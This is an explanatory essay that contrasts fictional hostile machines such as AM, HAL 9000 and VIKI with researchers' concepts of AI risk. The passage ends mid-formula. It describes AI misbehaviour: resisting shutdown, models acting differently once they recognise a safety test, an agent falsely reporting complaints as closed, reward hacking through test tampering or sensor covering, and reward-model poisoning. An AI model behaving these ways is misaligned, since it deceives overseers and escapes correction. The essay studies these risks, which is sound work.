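# Fictional malevolent AI and real AI risk: how characters such as AM shape expectations, and where they mislead

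## Hostile machines in fiction and what researchers mean by AI risk

Science fiction often features a robot or computer that people build to serve them but that ends up ruling, killing or tormenting them. Stories of this kind go back about a century. The most famous of these hostile machines are HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*; Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films; and AM, the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". The study of how real artificial intelligence might do grave harm is far younger. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of that study, calls most of the thinking before 2000 extremely speculative and dates more rigorous work from the following decade. Fiction had supplied a picture of dangerous AI long before researchers had any systems to compare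 with it.

### A century of machines that turn on people

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a play the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920. Čapek credited his brother Josef with inventing the word, from *robota*, the Czech term for the forced labour serfs owed their lords. Čapek's robots are artificial workers of flesh and blood, made by the thousand in a factory whose managers regard them as appliances. They revolt and exterminate humanity, sparing one builder because he works with his hands as they do. American pulp magazines soon published similar stories. The artificial brains in them had "a distinct tendency to go mad" and attack their creators, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry, which gives Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926) as an early example.

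Isaac Asimov began reading science fiction in the 1930s and quickly tired of this plot. He boiled it down to one phrase, "robots were created and destroyed their creator", and wrote the phrase out three times in a row to show how dull it had become; a University of Michigan page on his work reproduces the passage from his book *The Rest of the Robots*. The attitude behind such stories he called the "Frankenstein complex", meaning "the unreasoning human fear of robots". (The name is a little unfair to Mary Shelley. In her novel the creature turns violent only after its maker has abandoned it, and it was the films that encouraged audiences to see it as evil from the start.)

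Asimov's objection was practical. As an essay from Aberystwyth University explains, he thought of robots as manufactured goods, which would have safety features just as knives have hilts and stairs have banisters. For his own stories he invented the Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared explicitly in 1942. They forbid a robot to harm people, or to disobey them unless obeying would cause harm. Asimov admitted, with some relief, that the laws were ambiguous enough to give him plots for years. They were his answer to the murderous robot, but they raised a different problem, which is that a robot can follow its rules and still go wrong.

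During the Cold War, the threat in fiction shifted from robots to central computers, and three of the best-known examples appeared within three years. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes charge of humanity. AM, in Ellison's 1967 story, grows out of the computers of three warring powers and kills all but five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. HAL 9000 (1968) turns on its crew after an order to keep a secret conflicts with its basic purpose of giving true information. Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator* (1984), starts a nuclear war when people try to switch it off.

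Later films moved the machine into the home, a shift that Western Sydney University's *From HAL 9000 to M3GAN* connects with the spread of AI and robotics in everyday life. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot named Ava manipulates a young programmer into helping her escape her maker's house. In *M3GAN* (2022), a companion doll becomes dangerously protective of an orphaned girl. Films also continued to show machines that threaten the world. The villain of the 2023 *Mission: Impossible* film is a rogue AI named the Entity, which Business Insider (2023) placed in a line of screen AIs going back to HAL. *The Creator*, which KQED reviewed the same year, opens with the nuclear destruction of Los Angeles, for which people blame humanoid robots. When Netflix released *Atlas* in 2024, RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue* called an AI that breaks through its programming the most familiar device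 in the genre.

### The hateful machine and the logic-glitch villain

The literary critic John B. Ower compared AM and HAL in *Manacle-Forged Minds* (1974), and the two are still useful for classifying other hostile machines in fiction. AM is the model of the hateful machine, which wants people to suffer and harms them out of hatred or revenge. HAL is the model of the logic-glitch villain, which harms people because its orders conflict or because it reasons strictly from a badly written rule. Ower argues that this difference in motive may matter little to HAL's crew, because a rigid response to a messy situation can be "as malign in its results as deliberately willed transgression".

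The sorting is rough. HAL is hard to place because Arthur C. Clarke's novel gives it guilt and terror as well as contradictory orders. Reference works reflect this mix. HAL is "neurotic" in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* entry and "psychotic" in *Fiction, Computers in*, while the University of Michigan's *Science Fiction Filmsite* describes it as sticking to its mission "a little bit too perfectly". Colossus feels nothing and disobeys everyone. Skynet is harder still to place, since it attacks because people try to turn it off, which requires neither hatred nor a contradiction in its orders.

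Nearly all these machines are conscious. Most science fiction writers would agree that a machine has to be self-aware to count as an AI, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the subject. The moment when a computer "wakes up" is a convention of its own. Researchers who work on AI risk use definitions that concern what a system does and whether anyone can stop it, and these do not require self-awareness.

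### How developers make a language model

Present concern centres on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers run the model over a huge body of text, including science fiction, and at each position a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats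 this over an enormous number of tokens. Predicting text well requires learning a good deal about grammar, facts, how arguments are structured, and how different kinds of characters tend to speak.

A model fresh from pretraining only continues documents. If someone types in a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, as if the document were an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good replies. They then have it generate many replies, score them, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The scores can come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. According to a summary of the second International AI Safety Report, reprinted in *AI Safety* (2026), capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

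This makes the film convention of an AI breaking through its programming a poor fit. Engineers do write instructions for a model and filters around it, but no one writes out its behaviour line by line. Its behaviour comes from parameters adjusted in training, and nobody can simply read a goal off them. Training strengthens whatever earned a high score, even where that differs from what the developers intended.

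The last step is to let the model act. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. An agent works in a loop. A person sets a task, and the model produces text. A surrounding program reads part of that text as a command, such as a web search or a line of code, carries it out, and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then produces the next command, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. In 2023, Burden et al. could still describe models of this family as generally not much use for practical tasks. That judgement is now outdated. At a major cybersecurity contest in 2025, an agent finished among the best 5% of teams, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

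### Alignment, misalignment, misuse and loss of control

Four terms recur below, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a bookshop uses an AI agent to handle customer complaints.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The bookshop's agent is aligned if it refunds customers who are owed money, refuses refunds to those who are not, and asks the owner about doubtful cases. Burden et al. define alignment by the values of "a particular entity", which may be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. This definition doesn't specify whose values the system should follow, which matters for misuse.

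Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what people intended, whether or not it bears anyone ill will. Suppose developers train an agent by scoring how many complaints it closes within a day. The agent may then mark complaints as closed when it hasn't solved them, with no malice or moment of awakening involved. Customers lose money while the owner's figures look good.

Misuse is harm that people do using an AI system. For example, a fraudster has the same model write convincing refund notices in the bookshop's name and collects card numbers from the customers who reply. The model does exactly what the fraudster intends, so by the narrowest reading of Burden et al.'s definition, it is aligned with the fraudster.

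Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. In the bookshop example, the owner would notice the false closures and tell the agent to stop, but it would carry on, perhaps from copies on computers the owner cannot reach. A bookshop would survive this, but researchers worry about systems with far more ability and access. ASIS International, reporting on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, describes loss of control as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control, and treats it as a hypothesised risk. Researchers take the hypothesis seriously enough to plan work on it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives loss-of-control risk assessment its own heading.

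The International AI Safety Report, the work of an expert group under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts AI risks into three classes. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists them as malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Malicious use covers people who intend harm, including the criminals who already use AI in cyberattacks. Malfunctions include loss of control, along with made-up facts, faulty code and bad medical advice. The systemic risks do not involve malice. A machine that hates has no obvious place in this scheme, although some of what such a machine does in fiction, such as resisting its operators, would count as loss of control.

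### Five questions for comparing the stories with the real concerns

A story can be wrong about why a machine is dangerous but right about how hard it would be to stop, so comparing fiction with researchers' concerns on five narrower questions is more useful than asking whether fiction is "right" about AI.

1. What is the motive? AM wants revenge and HAL wants to escape an impossible position. A misaligned model may have nothing that deserves the name of motive beyond a tendency that training has strengthened. Researchers also argue that a system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid a shutdown, which brings Skynet closer to their concerns than AM.

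2. Where does the motive come from? In fiction the usual origins are an awakening, mistreatment or a bad order. For a language model the places to look are the text it learned from, the scores that shaped it and the instructions it receives in use.

3. Does the danger show itself? A villain generally makes itself known sooner or later, since the plot depends on it. Real systems are under no such obligation. Some models can now tell a safety test from ordinary use and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's account of the 2026 report, so a clean test result may mean less than it seems to.

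4. By what means does the harm come about? Fictional machines favour missiles, metal bodies and locked doors. An AI agent works through whatever its users have connected it to, which is more likely to be e-mail, program code and payment systems.

5. What part do people play? On screen they are mostly victims, or the one scientist who should have known better. Ower saw more in AM and HAL than that, and read both machines as magnified images of their makers' own failings. With real systems the human part is larger and duller: somebody chooses the score, somebody decides that the testing has gone on long enough, and somebody connects the agent to the company's bank account.

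## AM and the idea of a machine that hates

Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" runs thirteen pages in the March 1967 issue of the science fiction magazine IF, and AM's history takes up less than one of them. A prisoner named Gorrister, who has told this history a thousand times before, tells it to another prisoner, Benny, as a sort of bedtime story.

In Gorrister's version, the Cold War becomes a third world war, which drags on and becomes too complicated for people to manage. China, Russia and the United States each sink shafts and build a computer to run their side. All three machines are called AM, which first stands for Allied Mastercomputer and later for Adaptive Manipulator. The builders keep adding parts until the machines honeycomb the planet. Then "one day AM woke up and knew who he was". AM links itself into a single mind and feeds in the data for killing until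 only five people are left. By then people call it the Aggressive Menace, but the machine prefers plain AM, as in "I think, therefore I am".

When the story opens, AM has kept four men and a woman alive underground for 109 years. It stops them ageing, starves them, and rebuilds their bodies and minds as it likes. When Benny tries to climb out, AM blinds him. AM later enters the mind of the narrator, Ted, and shows him a steel pillar covered in neon lettering about how much it hates humanity. Ted concludes that AM took revenge because people had given it the power to think but nothing to do with it, and it could not wander or belong anywhere.

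In the same passage Ted mentions an "innate loathing" that all machines have for their makers. This differs from a grievance because it needs no cause. Ted is also a poor witness. In the middle of a rant about how the other four are against him, he insists that AM has left his mind alone.

The five make a long march to find canned food. They find it, but AM has given them nothing to open the cans with, and Benny starts to eat Gorrister's face. Ted sees that AM can keep people alive but cannot revive the dead. He and Ellen, the only woman, kill the others with spears of ice, and then he kills her. In revenge, AM turns Ted into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot kill itself.

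### Ellison's reading, and AM's later career

Ellison described the story as a warning about the misuse of technology, especially military technology. When Jensen Toperzer (2013) asked him in *Interview with Harlan Ellison* how he pictured God in the story, he answered that AM is a god without mercy. He said it acts at random, as he believed the universe does when one person wins the lottery and another gets colon cancer, and that it is flawed because flawed people made it. He compared it to a knife, which can whittle a flute for a child or kill someone for their food stamps. He also seems to have felt a little sorry for AM, which has enormous powers but can't go anywhere, like "the unloved child of a family that doesn't pay it any attention".

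These remarks don't add up to one theory of why a machine would turn on people. The knife has no feelings about its owner and does harm only when someone misuses it, whereas the unloved child has a grievance. A random universe can't explain a grudge that lasts 109 years. Ellison also told Toperzer that AM's makers had programmed it only for war, which would make the massacre closer to obedience than revolt. He was explaining a character, and the inconsistency makes AM a richer one, but a reader who wants to know what could go wrong with a real system has to separate these explanations.

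AM reappeared in a computer game in 1995. Ellison, who disliked video games, helped to write it on a manual typewriter and recorded AM's voice himself. Each of the five prisoners faces an ordeal based on their own past, and usually has to do something decent to escape it. Gorrister finds his former wife's body on a hook in a meat locker and has to forgive her. The 1967 story does not specify which of the three computers woke first, but in the game the American one does, and it absorbs the other two. Ellison always maintained that nobody could win, although one of the seven endings destroys AM and wakes 750 people hibernating on the Moon. The game sold badly but later found a devoted following, and a new edition for consoles came out in 2025. Ellison played AM again in a BBC radio version in 2002. Players and listeners heard AM speak with an angry human voice, which probably made its hatred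 easier to believe.

Critics have mostly read AM as a god. The story supports this reading with manna, a burning bush, a plague of locusts and a heavenly choir singing "Go Down Moses". Charles J. Brady, in *The Computer as a Symbol of God* (1976), called the story a macabre Exodus, and Jeremy Withers (2017) compared AM's caverns with Dante's hell. The religious reading is convincing, and it also explains why the story has so little engineering in it, since nobody asks how a god became vengeful.

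### What the plot takes for granted

The story depends on AM being conscious, because AM's complaint is about what existence is like for it. Whether a real machine could be conscious is an open question. *Neuroscience in Fiction*, a Scientific American blog post on the story, notes that many neuroscientists do not think the qualities behind consciousness are necessarily unique to biological tissue. But a machine can endanger people without being conscious, as a guided missile does.

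The plot also gives AM a human sort of grievance, since it suffers from confinement, boredom and having nowhere to belong. These are troubles for a social animal whose ancestors did better when they roamed and had company. A chess program deals only with a board of 64 squares, and there is no reason to think this bothers it. Intelligence alone does not produce a wish for freedom, so a machine would need some other cause to resent its limits, and Ellison gives none beyond AM becoming self-aware.

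Finally, AM can do almost anything. It raises hurricanes, creates a bird with a head the size of a mansion, and keeps starving people alive for a century, failing only at raising the dead. Because AM is nearly omnipotent, readers never have to ask the questions that occupy researchers most, such as how a system would gain access to weapons and whether anyone would notice in time. Only the first step in AM's rise is ordinary. Three governments, each afraid of the other two, hand a war to machines because it has become too complex for people, and they keep enlarging the machines.

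### Instrumental goals and indifference

Researchers who worry about powerful AI generally reject the idea of an angry machine and argue from instrumental goals, meaning things worth having for almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro set out an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Whatever goal a system has, it will usually achieve more of it if it has more resources, keeps running, and nobody changes the goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A system that is good at planning therefore has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, unless something in its goal counts against doing so. People own the resources and control the switch, so a conflict can arise even if the system has no feelings about them.

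Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Its programmers meant well but made a mistake when specifying its goal.

The argument depends on conditions that are easy to forget. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers from the Sapience Project, a London think tank, points out that Omohundro's version covers only a restricted class of systems, such as those that improve themselves and pursue a measurable goal. The argument barely applies to a program that plans only one step ahead or has no stable goal. It also describes what would be useful to a system, which the system may fail to notice or be unable to get.

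The argument explains why AM kills almost everyone much better than it explains why AM tortures the five survivors. A war computer with almost any goal might kill the people who could turn it off. Once those people are dead, the survivors are no threat and own nothing, and keeping them alive takes effort, so no instrumental goal accounts for torturing them for 109 years. The torture makes sense only if AM wants people to suffer as an end in itself.

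Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to work full time on AI risk, wrote in a 2008 essay, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that an AI might neither love nor hate people and still have other uses for their atoms. He traced the expectation of hatred to anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human psychology into things that lack it. His example was the old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists never asked why a creature that evolved separately would find her attractive. They treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on the observer's mind. Ellison made a similar mistake with AM's resentment when he assumed that any mind in AM's position would feel as a human prisoner does.

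Eden reached the same conclusion and supported it with examples of how people treat animals. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to. He also appealed to Occam's razor, arguing that there is no need to assume human emotions will spontaneously appear in a machine.

That was a strong argument against AM in 2016. It is somewhat weaker when applied to language models, because they learn from human writing, which is full of grudges, so any resentful text they produced would have an obvious source (a later section deals with models that imitate villains). This doesn't make Ellison's plot more plausible, since AM's hatred arrives with self-awareness, but Eden's reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that hatred would have to arise "spontaneously".

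### What torment costs

A small calculation makes the difference between indifference and hatred exact. Suppose a machine can control 100 units of resources, of which people need 20 to live. It values its own units plus *w* times human welfare, so its total is

*U* = units + *w* × welfare.

The number *w* is how much the machine cares about people. The machine has three options. It can take everything, so people die and their welfare is 0. It can take everything but use 1 unit to keep five people alive and torment them, which sets welfare at −50. Or it can leave people their 20 units and keep 80, which sets welfare at, say, +50.

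| Option | Units kept | Welfare | *U* if *w* = −1 | *U* if *w* = 0 | *U* if *w* = 0.2 | *U* if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Take everything and torment five people | 99 | −50 | 149 | 99 | 89 | 49 |
| Leave people their resources | 80 | +50 | 30 | 80 | 90 | 130 |

With *w* = 0, the machine takes everything. People die as a result, but the machine never torments them, because torment would use up a unit and gain it nothing it values. It chooses torment over taking everything only when 99 − 50*w* is more than 100, or *w* is below −0.02. It chooses to leave people alone over taking everything only when 80 + 50*w* is more than 100, or *w* is above 0.4. Bostrom's paperclip maker has a *w* of zero, and AM's is negative.

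The exact thresholds depend on the invented resource figures, but the asymmetry would hold with other figures as long as cruelty takes few resources and restraint means giving up many. A machine that cares about people a little, with *w* at 0.2, still takes everything, while one that dislikes them a little, with *w* at −0.05, already spends resources on tormenting them.

A machine with *w* = 0 might still use cruelty for extortion, without any hatred. If a rival would hand over 5 units to make the torment stop, the machine might spend its 1 unit on tormenting. Unlike AM's cruelty, this kind ends when it no longer gains the machine anything.

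AM's decision to keep only five people looks odd by the same calculation. If each further group of five takes 1 unit and adds another −50 to welfare, a machine with *w* = −1 should use all 100 units and torment 500 people. AM had billions within reach and killed nearly all of them. Ellison needed a cast of five, but a machine that consistently hated people would have kept as many alive as its resources allowed.

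Some researchers treat a machine that hates as a separate danger from extinction. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. AM's torture of five people for 109 years falls well short of that. It adds up to 545 years of suffering, which is terrible but tiny compared with the suffering in a large country during one bad year. A system with AM's values would meet the definition if it were more consistent and had room to expand.

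### Could anything real resemble AM?

People who study AI risk often dismiss AM briefly, on the grounds that no real system would want people to suffer. That is a fair reply to Ellison's plot, but it is too hasty as a claim about every possible system, because *w* can fall below zero without the system waking up or holding a grievance.

The simplest way to get such a machine is to put a minus sign in the wrong place, as OpenAI did in 2019 while training GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by present standards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the set-up. Human labelers read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and picked the best, which in one task meant the most "positive and happy". A second model, the reward model, learned from about 5,000 such choices to predict which text people would like. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 to maximize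 the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting too far from its original writing.

During one run, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. An error like that would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model went on writing natural English. Training now rewarded the text people would rate lowest. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit writing, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished. They suggested giving training a mechanism like the cord that lets any worker in a Toyota factory stop the line.

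For a few hours, a real system did have a negative *w* of a sort. It competently optimized for what people liked least. This differs from reward hacking, where the score has the right sign but the system finds a way to cheat it. GPT-2 otherwise had nothing in common with AM. It could only write text, it had no means of resisting correction, and anyone who glanced at its output would have seen that something was badly wrong. That visibility is the main reason to think a plain sign error is unlikely to lead to disaster. The more completely a system's goal is reversed, the sooner a tester should notice, unless the system is capable enough to hide it.

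Bad data can have a similar effect to bad code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained a modern reward model on 1,000 preference pairs from a single subject area, each favouring a harmful answer. The model's preferences then reversed in seven other areas absent from the new data, and more completely than the underlying language model's preferences did after training on the same data. The researchers chose the harmful data deliberately, and a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary examples would have a good chance of catching the reversal. The result suggests that such a model may represent "which answer is better" as something close to a single direction, which a modest amount of data can reverse. Most developers use reward models to train their language models, so an unnoticed reversal would carry over to those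 models.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues more generally in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* that an attempt at alignment that nearly succeeds could turn out worse than one that fails completely. An AI that only makes paperclips would kill everyone and fill space with paperclips, which don't suffer. An AI that has learned most of what people value might instead fill space with living minds in terrible conditions if, for example, it has learned that people should be alive and conscious but not that they should be free of pain.

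In the calculation above, reversing the sign turns a machine with *w* = 1 into a tormentor with *w* = −1, but leaves a machine with *w* = 0 unchanged. Only a machine that somebody has taught to care about people could therefore become AM through a single sign error. Yudkowsky concluded from a similar thought that the first very powerful systems should have designs far removed from any that could produce a fate worse than death. That may mean giving them narrow tasks and leaving a full account of human values for later.

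There are good replies to Tomasik. A developer skilled enough to get nearly all of human values into a machine would presumably also check the sign. Present language models have no single parameter corresponding to *w*, and an error in values spread throughout a model is more likely to produce a muddle than a precise reversal. Most ways of getting human values slightly wrong also don't involve mass suffering. Nobody has measured the probability of any of this. Tomasik argues about what is possible, and that argument seems sound. I don't think it shows that alignment work is dangerous on balance, because abandoning the work leaves *w* near zero, where everyone dies.

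Spite could also come from training that works as designed. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), by Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, defines spite as a preference for frustrating what others want, held for its own sake at least under some conditions. The paper focuses on situations where several powerful AI systems bargain with, threaten and punish each other. If developers train systems against each other in games where one side's loss is the other's gain, a system earns reward by hurting its opponent and may learn to value the harm itself. Human raters could also reinforce spite by approving vindictive replies. This kind of spite need not be aimed at humanity, but a spiteful system would accept a loss to make a rival worse off, while an indifferent one would not.

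The three say they don't know how likely this is, or whether work to prevent it would make much difference. Most commercial training rewards a model for helping a user, which is very different from a zero-sum contest. The case for paying attention is that the remedy takes little effort, since developers can look for spiteful behaviour and stop rewarding it without first solving the rest of alignment.

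The last possibility is that the hatred belongs to a person who controls the AI. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann point out in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits, including Hitler, Stalin and Mao, contributed to some of the worst catastrophes in history. They worry that advanced AI could give such a person more power than any earlier dictator had, and for longer. The AI itself would not need to be malicious, since it could be perfectly aligned with an owner whose *w* is negative.

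This is the easiest of these routes to believe, because cruel people have repeatedly gained control of states and used whatever technology was available. The later step, from a cruel ruler to suffering on an astronomical scale, is doubtful because it requires AI far beyond anything a dictator has yet controlled, and everyone else would have to fail to stop him. Among other measures, Althaus and Baumann propose testing candidates for high office for malevolent traits, using tests that are hard to cheat.

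## The machine that turns on people through faulty logic

HAL 9000 has no grudge against the people it kills. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* it runs the spaceship Discovery, plays chess with the crew and talks to them in a mild, friendly voice. Then it reports an antenna fault that nobody can find. The two astronauts who are awake, David Bowman and Frank Poole, shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it, and HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, cuts off life support to the hibernating crew, and refuses to let Bowman back in.

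### Conflicting orders: HAL and the computers that a paradox destroys

The film leaves HAL's motive open, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel explains it. HAL's basic purpose is to pass on information accurately, but it has orders to hide the mission's real purpose from Bowman and Poole. In Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer works out that this contradiction made it paranoid. Killing the crew would let HAL obey both orders, because nobody would be left to ask questions.

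That reasoning is sounder than the word "glitch" suggests. HAL has orders to tell the crew everything and to keep a secret from them. It can't obey both while the crew is alive, but it breaks neither once they are dead. It has no higher-ranking order not to kill people. In an early draft of the story, the computer, then called Socrates, does have such an order. It refuses to turn off the oxygen of people in hibernation because Asimov's First Law forbids it.

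HAL also has a simpler motive, because the astronauts plan to switch it off. It tells Bowman that the mission is too important to let him jeopardize it. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, so HAL would have had a reason to resist even if its orders had been consistent.

On television, contradictions destroyed machines instead of making them dangerous. *Star Trek* used the idea twice within five weeks in 1967. In "The Changeling", a space probe named Nomad has killed the four billion inhabitants of a star system because its mission is to eliminate whatever is imperfect. Captain Kirk points out that Nomad is itself imperfect because it mistook him for its maker, and it blows up. In "I, Mudd", Kirk tells an android named Norman that everything Harry Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd then says, "I am lying." Norman burns out, and the androids he coordinates shut down.

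Only Norman faces a real paradox, because Mudd's sentence can't be consistently true or false. Nomad's rule simply requires Nomad to destroy itself. But both episodes assume that a machine has to settle every question it is asked by deduction. Ordinary software gives this idea a little support, since a badly written program can loop forever or crash when dividing by zero. Engineers handle such cases with time limits and error messages, so the usual result is a failed request.

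### A badly drawn rule: VIKI and the Zeroth Law

In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, the central computer VIKI concludes that people will cause their own extinction if nobody stops them. It controls its manufacturer's newest robots over a network, and it sends them out to impose a curfew and attack anyone who resists. The film's robots are supposed to follow Asimov's Three Laws, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. VIKI has extended this law from individual people to humanity.

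Asimov had made the same extension himself. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the computers that manage the world economy apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. His novel *Robots and Empire* (1985) calls this rule the Zeroth Law because it takes precedence over the other three. Under it, a robot may not harm humanity or, by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm.

VIKI's conclusion follows from this rule and two beliefs, that free people will destroy humanity and that confining them would prevent it. The problem is that the rule doesn't mention freedom, so VIKI doesn't count the loss of it as a harm.

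The clause about inaction causes many of the problems. A robot could obey a plain ban on harming people by standing still, but a ban on allowing harm sets no limit on how far it must intervene. Jack Williamson showed where this leads in "With Folded Hands" (1947), whose robots have orders to serve people and guard them from harm. They protect people from stress, bad habits and every risk, until people have nothing left to do. Asimov tried removing the clause in "Little Lost Robot", where robots keep dragging workers away from small doses of radiation, so the managers order some robots without the inaction clause. One of these robots could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to catch it.

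VIKI is also very sure of its forecast. Asimov's books treat this question more subtly than the film does. The robot Giskard acts on the Zeroth Law but can't be certain that he has helped humanity, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. Another robot, Daneel, later explains that injury to humanity is harder to judge than injury to a person, because humanity is an abstraction.

Plots of both sorts seem to be common. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had Google's language model Gemini recall hundreds of science fiction works and label why the machines in them made bad decisions. Across about 13,000 moments, the most common label was misinterpreting directives (14.8%), followed by utilitarian calculation (14.6%), which is roughly VIKI's error. Conflicting goals, which is HAL's, accounted for 11.9%. Neither hatred nor revenge is among the ten most common labels.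 Gemini worked from memory and chose the labels, so the figures are only a rough guide, but AM may be less typical of fictional machines than its fame suggests.

### Why a trained model doesn't fail by deduction

In all these stories, the machine works out what to do from rules that somebody has written into it. Programmers once built AI this way. The expert systems of the 1980s applied hand-written if-then rules, and two of those rules could contradict each other. A language model has parameters shaped by training instead of a list of such rules.

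Mudd's paradox would therefore not harm the model, which would process "I am lying" with the same arithmetic as any other sentence. Its training text includes many discussions of the liar paradox, so it would probably respond with a short explanation of why the sentence is puzzling. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning can get stuck repeating itself, but a length limit will stop it.

Developers write rules for language models, but many of these rules are given to the model as text alongside the user's request, and they influence what it does without binding it. Sermanet and colleagues tested this with 51 dilemmas based on science fiction, counting only the answers on which three human raters all agreed. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the raters' judgement on 79.4% of these answers with no rules in its prompt, and on 91.0% with Asimov's Three Laws. When the prompt also told it to swap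 good and bad, the figures fell to 23.3% without rules and 70.9% with the Laws. This comparison somewhat overstates the Laws' effect, because a model with rules only had to decide whether an answer broke them, which is easier than judging whether it was desirable. Even so, the Laws worked like strong advice, whereas Asimov's robots can't knowingly break them.

Conflicting orders also affect a real AI agent differently from HAL. Suppose the bookshop from the first section tells its agent to answer every customer truthfully, but never to mention that one batch of books has missing pages. If a customer asks about the missing pages, the agent might refuse to answer, change the subject, tell the truth or lie. Its response will depend on its training and the exact wording, and may vary between attempts. This is much less dramatic than what HAL does, but harder to predict.

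### Reward hacking: the robot that covers its sensor

If nobody writes down a model's goals, we have to look for mistakes in its training. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI testing, lists several forms. A system can exploit errors in a learned reward model, write code that passes only the visible tests, tamper with the software that runs the test, or neglect whatever nobody measures.

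A hypothetical cleaning robot is in a room with 10 units of dust. Its score starts at zero, and it loses one point for each unit of dust its sensor detects and each unit of effort it spends. Cleaning takes 4 units of effort and leaves 1 unit of dust. Covering the sensor takes 1 unit of effort and leaves all 10 units of dust, but the sensor then detects none.

| Option | Dust in the room | Dust the sensor sees | Effort | Score | Score if real dust counted |
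|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Cover the sensor | 10 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −11 |

Covering the sensor gets by far the best score, although by the owner's standard it is worse than doing nothing. A robot that planned ahead would choose it without any mistake in reasoning. The fault is in the measure, which counts the dust the sensor detects when the owner cares about the dust in the room.

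A robot that learns by training can reach the same result without planning anything or having any idea of deceiving its owner. During training it tries many movements and eventually happens to park with its sensor against a curtain. The score jumps to −1, so training makes that movement more likely, and after enough repetitions the robot heads for the curtain whenever someone switches it on.

Penalizing the robot for covering its sensor would discourage only that trick. A penalty above 4 would make cleaning score higher than covering the sensor. But if the robot can also push the dust under a rug, where the sensor can't detect it, with an effort of 2, it scores −2, which is still better than cleaning. The designer would have to anticipate every such trick or find a way to measure the dust itself.

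### Goal misgeneralization: the agent that runs past the coin

Even when the measure is perfect, a system can learn a goal that fits its training cases but differs from the intended one elsewhere. This is called goal misgeneralization. Suppose the cleaning robot's score counts real dust, but in every training room the dust lies along the walls. A robot that follows walls will score as well as one that looks for dust. In a room with dust in the middle of the floor, it will keep following the walls and miss the dust.

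*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. The reward had been correct throughout, since only the coin earned points, but running right had worked just as well in training as going for the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

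Their formal definition has two parts. The agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its behaviour must look more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of a mechanism with no goal. If τ is the recorded sequence of situations and actions, the second condition is

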